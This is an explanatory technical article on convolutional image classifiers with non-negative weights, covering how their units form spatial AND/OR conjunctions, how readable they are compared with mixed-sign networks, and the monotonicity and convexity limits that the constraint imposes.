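# Image classifiers with non-negative convolutional weights and how to read their decisions

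## What a convolutional classifier computes and why negative weights make it hard to read

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "car" or "tabby cat", to a picture. Many are convolutional neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units connected by numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the labels come out right. A unit excites another through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative one. In a positively constrained convolutional network, no weight can be negative. A pattern that such a network detects can raise the score of a class but never lower it, so a reader can describe each score as a spatial arrangement of patterns joined by "and" and "or", without "not". Ordinary networks mix positive and negative weights, which is one reason people find their decisions hard to follow.

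### From pixels to a class score

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. Convolution slides a much smaller grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the value underneath and adds up the products. The network then adds a bias, a number that is the same at every position, and applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

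Take a three-by-three image with a bright block in its upper right corner, and a kernel for vertical edges that run from dark on the left to bright on the right:

$$
\text{image}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\text{kernel}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The kernel fits into the image in four positions. The sums are 2 at the top left, 0 at the top right, 1 at the bottom left and 0 at the bottom right. Adding a bias of −0.5 gives 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU then replaces the negative values with 0, which leaves 1.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. This grid of outputs is a channel, in effect a map of where the edge occurs. Pooling then shrinks the map by merging neighbouring values. Max pooling keeps only the largest value, here 1.5, and discards its exact location.

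A colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue. Each kernel has one grid of weights for every input channel and produces one output channel. The next layer takes these output channels as its input, so later layers respond to arrangements of what earlier layers have detected.

Suppose that a second kernel, for horizontal edges, has a pooled value of 1 on the same image. The last layer combines the two pooled values into a score, or logit, for each class. With weights of 2 and −1, the class "door" scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. With weights of −1 and 2, the class "shelf" scores 0.5. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives "door" about 82% and "shelf" about 18%.

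Softmax calculates each class's probability from the scores of all the classes, so new evidence for "shelf" lowers the probability of "door" even when the score of "door" stays the same. A guarantee that no pattern can count against a class therefore applies to the class's score, not to its probability.

### The constraint

Each unit in this example computes the same formula from its inputs $x_j$, weights $w_j$ and bias $b$:

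$$
a=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j+b\Big)
$$

The non-negative weight constraint requires $w_j \ge 0$ for every weight it covers and leaves $b$ unconstrained. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) uses this definition for fully connected layers, where each unit has a separate weight for every input. The definition also applies to a convolutional layer, which is a fully connected layer where most weights are zero and the rest repeat from position to position. The constraint may cover all layers or only those from a stated layer upward. If it applies from the first layer, the network cannot contain the edge kernel above, because two of that kernel's weights are −1.

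Non-negative weights are easy to confuse with non-negative activations, which every ReLU network has because ReLU sets negative values to zero, whatever the signs of the weights. Some methods for reading ordinary networks depend on non-negative activations. *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, an EPFL thesis, splits the activations of ordinary classifiers into non-negative factors and obtains heatmaps that pick out parts of objects. Those classifiers can still have negative weights. Each activation is multiplied by a weight before it reaches the next unit, so a positive activation with a negative weight subtracts from that unit's sum. Inputs are certain never to subtract only when the activations and weights are both non-negative.

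### When large contributions cancel

The problem with subtraction is clearest in a unit that receives a lot of input but produces almost no output. For example, a dog detector could have a bias of zero and four inputs, two for dog patterns and two for car patterns. In a picture of a dog leaning out of a car, it might receive the following.

| Pattern | Input | Weight | Contribution | Output without this pattern |
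|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Snout | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Wheel | 4 | −2.5 | −10 | 10.5 |
| Windscreen | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2.5 |

The contributions add up to an output of 0.5. A patch with only a trace of fur (an input of 0.25) would also give 0.5, so the same output can come from a near-empty patch or from one in which strong evidence on both sides almost cancels. No single input explains the output either. Fur contributes sixteen times the entire output, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.5, as does removing the snout, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. Removing the wheel raises the output by 10. Whether fur seems to matter much therefore depends on whether the inputs are ranked by contribution or by the effect of removing them.

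A positively constrained unit can also have a small output despite large contributions. With the same fur and snout inputs, no car inputs and a bias of −12, it again produces 0.5. But the 12 is a fixed threshold that a reader can look up before seeing any image. A low output can therefore only result from too little evidence, whereas in the mixed unit it may also result from the presence of something else.

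In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) looked for this state in trained vision models. A maximally tense image excites and inhibits the same feature at once. One of their cases is a curve detector in InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier that researchers have studied unit by unit. They point out that standard interpretability tools do not suit inhibition well, because ReLU passes positive sums through but turns every negative sum into zero. Sums of −0.1 and −100 give the same output, so the output does not show how strongly the unit was inhibited. Tense images are extreme by design, so they show that real units can reach this state, but not how often everyday photographs put them there.

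### Wheels, windows and curves

The introductory essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses a few units in InceptionV1 to argue that one can read meaningful algorithms off a network's weights. One is a car detector in mixed4c, a mid-to-late layer, that responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top.

In a convolutional layer, the weights between two channels form a small grid with one weight for each relative position, so the grid shows where a feature counts as evidence. A wheel, for example, is evidence for a car only in the right place. Non-negative weights can express this with large values in the lower rows of the wheel grid and zeros above, so that a wheel near the top has no effect. If the upper rows held negative values instead, a wheel there would count against a car, and a picture of a car transporter, with wheels high and low,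 could leave the unit barely active.

Sign changes like this occur in the same network. The curve detectors in an earlier layer, mixed3b, receive input from simpler curve detectors through five-by-five grids of weights. Where the two detectors have similar orientations, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. Where the orientations are opposed, the earlier detector inhibits the later one at every point along the curve. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other. In the detector it examines, one of the two main groups of weights activates on the left and inhibits on the right, so the same input pattern can count for or against the feature depending on its position.

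These cases are also evidence that a network with negative weights can be readable. Olah and colleagues expected a mess but found orderly structure, including inhibition. However, the circuits (small groups of connected features) they studied often had fewer than a dozen features and spanned only a few layers, and negative weights make a network harder to read as depth increases.

The reason lies in the derivative. For a single layer, *MonoNet*, a proposal for readable networks that uses the same constraint, writes the effect of input $j$ on unit $i$ as

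$$
\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j}=\sigma'(\cdot)\,w_{ij},
$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function. ReLU never slopes downward, so across one layer the sign of the weight settles the direction of the influence. Across two layers the influence is a sum over all the paths between input and output, and each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that the unit in the middle is active.

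Suppose a pattern inhibits unit A with weight −2 and excites unit B with weight 1, and both units inhibit a class score, A with weight −3 and B with weight −4. While both units are active, strengthening the pattern changes the score at a rate of (−2)(−3) + (1)(−4) = +2. In another image, where something else has switched A off, the rate is −4. The same pattern is therefore evidence for the class in one image and against it in another, even though the weights are the same. With non-negative weights, every product is zero or positive, so this reversal cannot happen however many layers the network has.

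InceptionV1 uses such entangled paths to recognize dogs. Over three layers, it keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, then both feed units that respond to a head facing either way. A left-facing snout therefore supports the final "dog head" response through one pathway while suppressing the other pathway to it.

Negative weights are only part of what makes networks hard to read. InceptionV1 also contains polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its car feature over units that mostly detect dogs. When such a unit has a positive weight, the reader still can't tell from the weight whether a dog or a car raised the score. The non-negativity constraint does not itself rule out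 such units.

### Mechanistic readings and attribution maps

A mechanistic reading explains a decision in terms of the network's own units and weights, and someone can check it by intervening on them. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) takes the idea from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience, where explaining a phenomenon means finding the parts that produce it, establishing what each part does, and showing how their organisation brings about the result. Researchers can also rebuild the mechanism from the explanation, as a team at OpenAI did with the curve detectors. They worked out from the weights how lines and early curves combine, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to match. When shown the same synthetic images, the artificial and trained detectors responded very similarly. Olah and colleagues propose a smaller test, in which anyone who understands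 a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights.

An attribution map is a picture that shows how much of a class score is attributed to each pixel or region. Software usually computes it after training, for one image and one class at a time. Rabiza grants that saliency maps, the most familiar kind, help researchers find the relevant parts of a network, but holds that they may not be a complete mechanistic explanation on their own. A map marks places in the image but omits the steps the network took to compute the score from them.

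Mixed signs widen the gap between the two. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) presents a method that passes responsibility from an output unit down through the layers. It follows only excitatory connections and divides responsibility according to each connection's weight and the strength of its input. For the dog detector in the table, this rule would assign 64% to fur, 36% to the snout and nothing to the wheel, yet removing the wheel would make the response 21 times as large. A map that kept the negative contributions would assign 1,600% of the output to fur and −2,000% to the wheel. The shares add up to 100% once the snout and the windscreen are included, but few readers would consider them an explanation. In a positively constrained network, all connections are excitatory, so a method that follows only excitatory connections leaves out only the biases.

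### Where the idea came from

The hope that models would be easier to understand without subtraction predates today's image classifiers. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a table of data, such as a collection of photographs with one per column, as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. One table holds a set of basic images, and the other holds the amount of each basic image in each photograph. The method therefore approximates each photograph by adding basic images together, and no basic image can cancel out part of another.

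*Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999), published in *Nature*, made the method widely known. Lee and Seung applied it to a database of faces and the text of an encyclopedia, and argued that the non-negativity constraint leads to components that are parts of the whole. The method is usually contrasted with principal component analysis, which also rebuilds data from a few components but lets them have any sign. The review *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* explains that components with arbitrary signs lack intuitive meaning, and that a pixel of negative brightness has no meaningful interpretation.

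Jacek Zurada, an engineer at the University of Louisville, applied the idea to neural networks. In *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, a lecture abstract, Zurada (2014) gives "cancellations of terms" as one reason why networks are less than transparent, and offers matrix factorisation and networks with non-negative weights as related remedies. In *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, Chorowski and Zurada (2015) trained constrained classifiers on handwritten digits and Reuters news articles. They compared the patterns these networks learned with those from unconstrained networks, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, and concluded that the constraint made the network's operation easier to interpret.

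Part of the case for non-negative weights rests on an analogy with people. Ayinde and Zurada (2018) start from the common belief that humans analyse complicated things by breaking them into understandable pieces, and connect non-negativity with this habit. The analogy makes it plausible that the constraint helps human readers, but testing this requires comparing actual explanations. Other fields have adopted the constraint for a more modest reason. *Deep in the Bowel*, which predicts the chemical products of gut bacteria from microbial abundance, uses non-negative weights because they give each contribution a clear direction.

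The early classifiers were shallow, as Zurada acknowledged, though he saw parallels between their training and that of deeper networks. They were also multilayer perceptrons, without convolution. Each hidden unit in such a network has its own weight for every pixel, so a part it has learned, such as the upper loop of an 8, is tied to one place in the image. A convolutional layer applies the same kernel across the whole image, so it can detect the part anywhere and pass a map of where it occurred to the next layer.

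## How positive weights and thresholds form spatial conjunctions and disjunctions

When no weight is negative, the bias decides whether a unit that reads such maps requires all of the parts they record or accepts any one of them. With a negative bias written as a threshold $t$, the amount of summed evidence a unit needs before it responds, the unit's formula becomes

$$
y=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i-t\Big)
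$$

If three inputs are each either 0 (absent) or 1 (present) and all have a weight of 1, the output depends only on the threshold and on how many inputs are present.

| Inputs present | t = 0.5 | t = 1.5 | t = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the unit responds only to all three inputs together, so it is a conjunction unit. With a threshold of 0.5, any single input is enough, so it is a disjunction unit. A threshold of 1.5 requires at least two inputs, which can still be written as the first and second, or the first and third, or the second and third.

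Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts built logic out of such units in the 1940s. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), which retraces their work, shows that an excitatory unit with two inputs computes AND with a threshold of two and OR with a threshold of one. NOT requires a constant source of excitation and an inhibitory input that can silence it. With all three operations, a network can compute any function of yes-or-no inputs. The standard method is to list every combination of inputs for which the answer is yes, build a conjunction for each, and join the conjunctions with OR. Each conjunction specifies which inputs must be present and which must be absent, but a positively constrained network can only require inputs to be present.

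### Adding place

In a convolutional conjunction unit, the kernel also specifies where the inputs must lie relative to one another. Consider a detector for the letter L, in an image where inked pixels are 1 and blank ones 0:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The first layer has two kernels, each with a threshold of 2.5. One has three ones in a column and detects vertical strokes, and the other has three ones in a row and detects horizontal strokes. Each kernel outputs 0.5 where all three of its pixels have ink, and its map records that output at the middle pixel of the stroke. Here the vertical map is 0.5 at row 2, column 2, the horizontal map is 0.5 at row 3, column 3, and both are 0 everywhere else.

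The second layer has to establish that the horizontal stroke starts at the foot of the vertical one. In that arrangement, the middle of the horizontal stroke lies one step down and one step to the right of the middle of the vertical stroke. A two-by-two kernel, with one grid of weights for each map, expresses this:

$$
\text{vertical}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\text{horizontal}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad t=1.5
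$$

Over the L, the unit receives 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 and returns 0.5. If either stroke is missing or in the wrong place, it receives at most 1 and returns 0.

Max pooling over the whole map then gives 0.5. If the letter moves one pixel down and one to the right, the peak in the map moves with it and the pooled value stays the same. Write $V(r,c)$ for "there is a vertical stroke centred at row $r$, column $c$", and $H$ likewise for horizontal strokes. The pooled value is positive exactly when

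$$
\bigvee_{r,c}\big[\,V(r,c)\wedge H(r{+}1,c{+}1)\,\big]
$$

is true, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The kernel supplies the "and" between relative places, and pooling supplies the "or" over all the places where the arrangement might occur. Pooling over a smaller area gives "somewhere in this region" instead of "somewhere in the image".

The order of pooling and conjunction matters. If the network pooled each stroke map over the whole image before combining the results, it would compute "a vertical stroke somewhere and a horizontal stroke somewhere", which is also true of an upside-down T. The detector above gives 0 for that T because its horizontal stroke is centred directly below the vertical one and not a step to the right. Pooling over only a few pixels before the conjunction tolerates small shifts in the strokes' positions without accepting every arrangement.

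One could also write the formula in pixels, but it would be harder to understand. Each stroke is a conjunction of three pixels and the two strokes share a corner, so an L is a conjunction of five pixels, with one such conjunction for each position. Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rule Extraction from Binary Neural Networks with Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* that logical rules are comprehensible when their symbols are close to ordinary words, which single pixels are not. They therefore extract rules with a convolutional network. A formula about strokes is readable for the same reason, provided the units detect strokes.

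The detector also responds to a capital E, a hollow square and a solid black block, because each contains an L. Excluding them would require ink outside the L to lower the detector's response, which non-negative weights cannot do.

### When "or" comes before "and"

Handwriting makes an L harder to detect because its stroke may be upright (A) or slanted (B), and its foot may be flat (C) or curved (D). A detector that tolerates this variation should compute (A or B) and (C or D).

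No single unit with threshold $t$ can respond to A and C together and to B and D together, but not to A and B or to C and D, whatever the signs of its weights. To respond to the first two pairs, the weights for A and C must sum to more than $t$, and so must those for B and D, so the four weights must sum to more than $2t$. But the weights for each of the other two pairs must sum to at most $t$, so the same four weights must also sum to at most $2t$, which is impossible.

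Adding a second layer does not solve the problem if the threshold applies only to the final total, because two detections in one pair give the same total as one in each pair. For example, one unit can add A and B, another can add C and D, and a third can add those two sums and apply a threshold of 1.5. A letter with an upright stroke and a flat foot gives 1 + 1 = 2 and passes. A thick letter I that activates both the upright and the slanted detector also passes, because it gives 2 + 0 = 2.

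Raising the thresholds of the "or" units makes things worse. With a threshold of 0.5, each unit outputs 0.5 for one stroke and 1.5 for two. The L, an upright stroke with a flat foot, then totals 1 and the thick I totals 1.5, so no final threshold can accept the L and reject the I.

Replacing the sum with a maximum works because the larger of A and B is 1 whether one or both are present. An activation capped at 1 has the same effect. The remaining option is to expand the formula into (A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or (B and D). Each conjunction gets its own unit with a threshold of 1.5, and the network adds the units' outputs. The table compares the final outputs, where anything above 0 counts as "yes".

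| Present | Plain sum | Maximum or cap | List of conjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.5 (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Each repair has a cost. Ordinary max pooling compares positions within one channel, whereas upright and slanted strokes occupy two channels, so the network needs an extra maximum across channels. A cap has to be part of the activation function from the start. ReLU units can imitate it only by subtraction, since for a non-negative sum $s$,

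$$
\min(1,s)=\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1),
$$

and the minus sign is a negative weight. The definition of non-negative networks in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* leaves room for a built-in cap, as it only requires an activation function that never decreases. The list of conjunctions needs no special parts but grows quickly. Two pairs give four conjunctions, and ten pairs give 1,024.

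### Positive networks and AND-OR circuits

The difficulty with A and B arises because a ReLU unit's output is larger when more of its inputs are present. It doesn't arise in networks whose units are either on or off, such as those studied in *Positive Neural Networks in Discrete Time Implement Monotone-Regular Behaviors* (Ameloot and Van den Bussche, 2015). In these networks, weights are between 0 and 1, and a unit fires at the next time step if the weighted sum of its active inputs reaches 1.

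An AND-OR circuit is a loop-free diagram of gates, each of which computes the "and" or the "or" of earlier signals. Ameloot and Van den Bussche note that every such circuit is a special case of a positive network, because a single unit can replace each gate. With their threshold of 1, a unit with $n$ inputs becomes an AND gate if every weight is $1/n$ and an OR gate if every weight is 1. A firing OR gate sends the same signal for one stroke as for two, so the thick I is no longer classified as an L. A ReLU network can reproduce the same circuit gate by gate only if its "or" units use a cap or a maximum.

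They also prove that some formulas need an intermediate step. Their example, (A and B) or (C and D), swaps the ands and ors of the handwriting case. If an output unit receives the inputs directly and fires for both correct pairs, it must also fire for some wrong combination. An extra time step solves this by letting intermediate units detect each pair first. In a classifier, an extra layer does the same.

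A single unit with unequal weights can combine a conjunction with a disjunction. For "all $n$ of these and at least one of those $m$", Ameloot and Van den Bussche give each required input a weight of $m/(nm+1)$ and each alternative a weight of $1/(nm+1)$. For example, a unit that detects an L with both strokes and at least one of three serif shapes has a weight of 3/7 for each stroke and 1/7 for each serif. Both strokes alone total 6/7, as does one stroke with all three serifs, so neither combination reaches the threshold of 1. Both strokes and a single serif total exactly 1. With one required input and two alternatives, the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3.

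The link with circuits extends to inputs between 0 and 1. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) constructs a monotone network (one whose output never falls when an input rises) from any circuit of AND and OR gates. It first extends the circuit's function from inputs of 0 and 1 to the values between them. These constructions show what suitable weights could compute, but not whether training would produce them.

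### Reading formulas off trained weights

Some evidence on that point comes from networks whose weights can be positive or negative. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small fully connected networks on Boolean formulas, then tried to recover the formulas from the weights alone, mainly from their signs. They call this approach combinatorial interpretability.

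In one experiment, the network had sixteen inputs, sixteen hidden units and one output. The target formula joined the inputs into eight pairs with "and" and joined the pairs with "or". The raw grid of weights looked like noise. Adler and colleagues then kept only the hidden units that excite the output and placed the members of each pair side by side. This showed that the two inputs of a pair had almost identical weights in every unit and that the units had clearly negative biases. The network was therefore computing "and" on each pair. To recover the formula without knowing it in advance, they took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the input whose weights correlated most closely with its own. In networks trained on enough data, this almost always found all the pairs.

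The biases were also consistent with the threshold account. Over ten training runs for each case, the hidden units that excite the output had an average bias of −0.61 when the formula contained "and", and 0.0079 when it was a plain "or" of all the inputs.

However, the network did not assign one unit to each pair. One hidden unit responded to four different pairs. Inputs 3 and 11, which belonged together, shared six units, while inputs 3 and 4, which did not, shared two. The network distinguished these cases partly by how many units responded and partly through units that inhibit the output, which offset the false signal. A network constrained to positive weights cannot offset false signals this way. Adler and colleagues observe that a unit with only positive incoming weights could not distinguish four inputs belonging to one conjunction from four belonging to different ones. Under the constraint,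 a unit can exclude other conjunctions only if the weights on their inputs are at or near zero.

In the case closest to image recognition, a fully connected network had to decide whether a row of 128 pixels contained four consecutive pixels that were on. It learned an "or" over positions, with an "and" of four neighbouring pixels at each position, without being given that formula. It used about thirteen hidden units for each position, whereas a convolutional network could do the same with a single kernel of four ones, a threshold of 3.5 and max pooling.

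Adler and colleagues then tried to find the matches using only the hidden units that excite the output. This decoder gave a false alarm in 6.8% of the negative cases and missed 7.7% of the positive ones, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the full network. It also identified the exact set of matching positions in about 83% of cases, although the network was not trained to do this. The excitatory units alone were therefore enough to get most cases right, but the inhibitory units still contributed a good deal to the network's accuracy.

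The result most relevant to the handwriting problem came from the reverse kind of formula, eight "or" pairs joined by "and". The network learned an equivalent formula with negations, rather than the expected solution of computing the "or" pairs in the hidden layer and combining them at the output. Its hidden units detected pairs in which both inputs were absent, and any such pair counted against a "yes". That solution depends on negative weights. With only non-negative weights, a network would need a maximum or a cap, or a list of 2⁸ = 256 conjunctions.

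A reader who finds a conjunction in the weights also has to check that later layers depend on it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that a network may contain a readable feature without using it. It cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that suitable random networks with one hidden layer already make the "and" of every pair of inputs readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider.

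Another approach is to rule out unreadable networks before training starts. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) restricts training to networks that exactly compute combinations of AND, OR and XOR. XOR means "one or the other but not both", so this restriction, unlike non-negative weights, still allows negation.

### Where the logic is only approximate

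All these readings assume that a pattern is either present or absent. Real activations are graded, so a strong input can make up for a missing one. A unit with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5 requires all three inputs when none exceeds 1, but a single input of 3 would also activate it.

Whether a conjunction is genuine depends on how large the inputs can get. If input $j$ can never exceed $u_j$, then input $i$ is indispensable when

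$$
\sum_{j\ne i} w_j u_j\le t,
$$

and it is sufficient on its own at full strength when $w_i u_i>t$. In the L detector, no pixel exceeds 1, so neither stroke can exceed 0.5. One stroke therefore contributes at most 1, below the threshold of 1.5, and both strokes are indispensable at every shade of grey. If a stroke could reach 0.8, it would contribute 1.6 and the unit would report an L with no foot. In later layers of a ReLU network the possible maximum tends to be far larger than the values that occur in practice, so "and" may hold on ordinary photographs without being guaranteed.

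Faint inputs cause the opposite error. If every pixel of the L has ink of strength $p$, each stroke detector gives $3p-2.5$ and the L unit gives $12p-11.5$. The stroke detectors activate once $p$ exceeds about 0.83, but the L unit activates only above about 0.96. At $p=0.9$, the network detects both strokes in the right places but does not detect the L, even though the image satisfies the formula "vertical stroke and horizontal stroke".

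With unequal weights, the reader has to work out the formula from the numbers. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 mean "any of the three" at a threshold of 0.5, "the first, or both others" at 1.5, "the first and one of the others" at 2.5, and "all three" at 3.5. Training rarely produces such round values. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) finds that the exact sizes don't matter if training keeps the summed evidence far from the threshold. The network is then equivalent to one whose non-zero weights are all 1 or −1, although conversion software must check for inputs that always occur together. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) instead simplifies its networks after training. It replaces weights with their signs, layer by layer from the last, and compares the loss when it removes a weight.

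Intermediate thresholds are the hardest to describe in words. "At least two of three" takes three conjunctions, but "at least five of ten" takes 252. A three-by-three kernel over 64 channels has 576 inputs, and "at least half of them" takes a number of conjunctions more than 170 digits long. Such a unit is still an AND-OR formula in principle, but a person could only use the description "enough of these parts, in these places", along with the weights and the threshold.

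## What a network without negation can and cannot compute

The AND-OR formula of a positively constrained network never contains a "not". A short proof shows that, with graded inputs, every class score is therefore a monotone function, meaning it cannot fall when an input rises. As a result, some very simple tasks are impossible for any single score.

### Why a score can only rise

Take two images $x$ and $y$, where every pixel of $y$ is at least as bright as the same pixel of $x$. For any unit in the first layer,

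$$
\Big(\sum_j w_j y_j+b\Big)-\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j+b\Big)=\sum_j w_j\,(y_j-x_j)\ \ge\ 0,
$$

because neither the weights nor the differences in brightness are negative. The bias cancels out, so it may have either sign. An activation function that never decreases keeps the two sums in the same order, so every first-layer output is at least as large for $y$ as for $x$. Those outputs are the inputs to the second layer, where the same argument applies, and so on up to the class score.

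*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* proves this for fully connected networks and extends the proof to convolution, max pooling and skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to a later one. The proof covers max pooling because the largest of several values cannot fall when one of them rises.

Now consider "exactly one of two", or XOR. The target is 0 when neither input is present, 1 when one is, and 0 when both are. A monotone function $F$ must satisfy

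$$
F(0,0)\le F(1,0)\le F(1,1).
$$

If $F$ had an error below 0.5 on every input, $F(1,0)$ would be above 0.5 and $F(1,1)$ below it, which contradicts the second inequality. The worst error is therefore at least 0.5, no better than that of a network that always returns 0.5. One negative weight solves the problem, since $x_1+x_2-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ gives the right answer for all four inputs.

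Ordinary networks are universal approximators, meaning a large enough one can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. Non-negative networks lack this property because they cannot closely approximate XOR, however many layers they have.

The same theorem limits the shape of the region in which a score passes a chosen level. With two inputs plotted on a plane, the edge of that region can never slope upwards. A single score therefore cannot be used to test whether the left pixel is brighter than the right one, because brightening the right pixel would have to turn a pass into a fail. The region also cannot be surrounded by failing images, so mid-grey patches cannot pass while both darker and lighter ones fail. It cannot consist of separate pieces, because if two images pass, their pixel-by-pixel maximum passes too, along with every image on a steadily brightening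 path from either one to that maximum.

These limits matter less for photographs than the XOR example suggests. Monotonicity only restricts pairs of images in which one is at least as bright as the other at every pixel, which is hardly ever true of two photographs. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (2018) states that non-negative multilayer networks with suitable negative biases can implement any shattering of points, meaning any division of them into two groups. XOR contradicts this as a general claim, but the claim holds for on-off units when no image in the set is at least as bright as another at every pixel. Such a network can separate the images merely by memorising them. For each "yes" image, it checks that every pixel reaches that image's brightness and joins the checks with "and", then it joins the results for all the "yes"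 images with "or".

Fixing the signs of a single unit's inputs barely reduces the number of points it can shatter. Ameloot and Van den Bussche cite a result by Legenstein and Maass that a unit with $n$ inputs of fixed sign can shatter at most $n$ points, compared with $n+1$ for an unconstrained unit.

### What ReLU adds to the restriction

ReLU and maximum units make a positively constrained score convex as well as monotone. Convexity means that a blend of two images never scores higher than the same blend of their scores:

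$$
f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y)\le \lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(y),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.
$$

A weighted sum of pixels satisfies the convexity inequality with equality. If the inputs to a later unit satisfy the inequality, so does their weighted sum when the weights are non-negative, whereas a negative weight would reverse the inequality for its input. ReLU preserves the inequality because it is non-decreasing and convex, and the maximum does so for the same reason. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) prove monotonicity and convexity by induction over the layers and point out that convexity, unlike monotonicity, still holds when the first layer has negative weights.

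One consequence is that if two images score below a given threshold, every blend of them does too. For example, "the smaller of two inputs" is monotone and a natural graded version of "and". It is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.5 halfway between them. A convex function's value at the midpoint can't exceed the average of its values at the two ends, so it must be off by at least 0.25 at one of these three points. The network therefore cannot score moderate amounts of two patterns higher than it scores the stronger-scoring pattern at full strength. Its response also never levels off, since each further equal increase in the same inputs adds at least as much as the last.

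When every input is exactly 0 or 1, convexity does not in principle restrict what the network can compute, because no combination of zeros and ones is a weighted average of other combinations. The list of conjunctions from the previous section can still express any formula without "not".

The maximum itself is both monotone and convex, yet Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs*, prove that ReLU networks with non-negative weights can neither compute nor approximate it. Their proofs use polyhedral geometry, but a shorter argument is enough for two inputs. Every such network satisfies

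$$
f(1,1)+f(0,0)\ \ge\ f(1,0)+f(0,1),
$$

so two pieces of evidence together raise the score at least as much as their separate effects added up. A weighted sum satisfies this with equality, and ReLU preserves it because it is convex and never decreases. For the maximum, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so any network of this kind is wrong by at least 0.25 at one of the four points. This is why the "or" of upright and slanted strokes in the previous section needed a built-in maximum or cap. Max pooling gives a positively constrained network functions that it could not build from ReLU units of any number or depth.

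### When evidence for an 8 counts against a 3

All these limits apply to one score at a time, but a classifier picks the class with the highest score. Suppose that a handwritten 3 consists of arcs on the right, and an 8 has the same arcs plus matching ones on the left. Let $R$ and $L$ be 1 when the right and left arcs are present and 0 otherwise, and let the scores be

$$
s_3=2R,\qquad s_8=R+2L.
$$

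For a picture of a 3, the scores are $s_3 = 2$ and $s_8 = 1$, and softmax gives the 3 a probability of 73%. Drawing in the left arcs leaves $s_3$ at 2 but raises $s_8$ to 3, which lowers the probability of a 3 to 27%. Neither formula contains a negative weight, but among images with the right arcs, the classifier chooses 3 exactly when the left arcs are absent.

The choice depends on the difference $s_3-s_8$, and the difference of two monotone functions does not have to be monotone. It can be almost anything. If the slope of a function $f$ in each input never goes below $-K$, then

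$$
f(x)=\Big[f(x)+K\sum_j x_j\Big]-K\sum_j x_j,
$$

and both parts on the right are monotone. XOR becomes possible in this way with a "yes" score of $x_1+x_2$ and a "no" score of $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+0.5$. The "yes" score wins by 0.5 when exactly one input is present and loses by 0.5 otherwise.

Constraining only the last layer does not restrict the predictions of a classifier that uses softmax. The door and shelf classifier from the first section had weights of 2 and −1 for "door", and −1 and 2 for "shelf". Adding 1 to all four gives 3 and 0 for "door", and 0 and 3 for "shelf". The scores rise from 2 and 0.5 to 4.5 and 3, but they still differ by 1.5, so the probabilities remain 82% and 18%. Horizontal edges used to lower the "door" score and now have no effect on it, but the classifier makes the same decisions.

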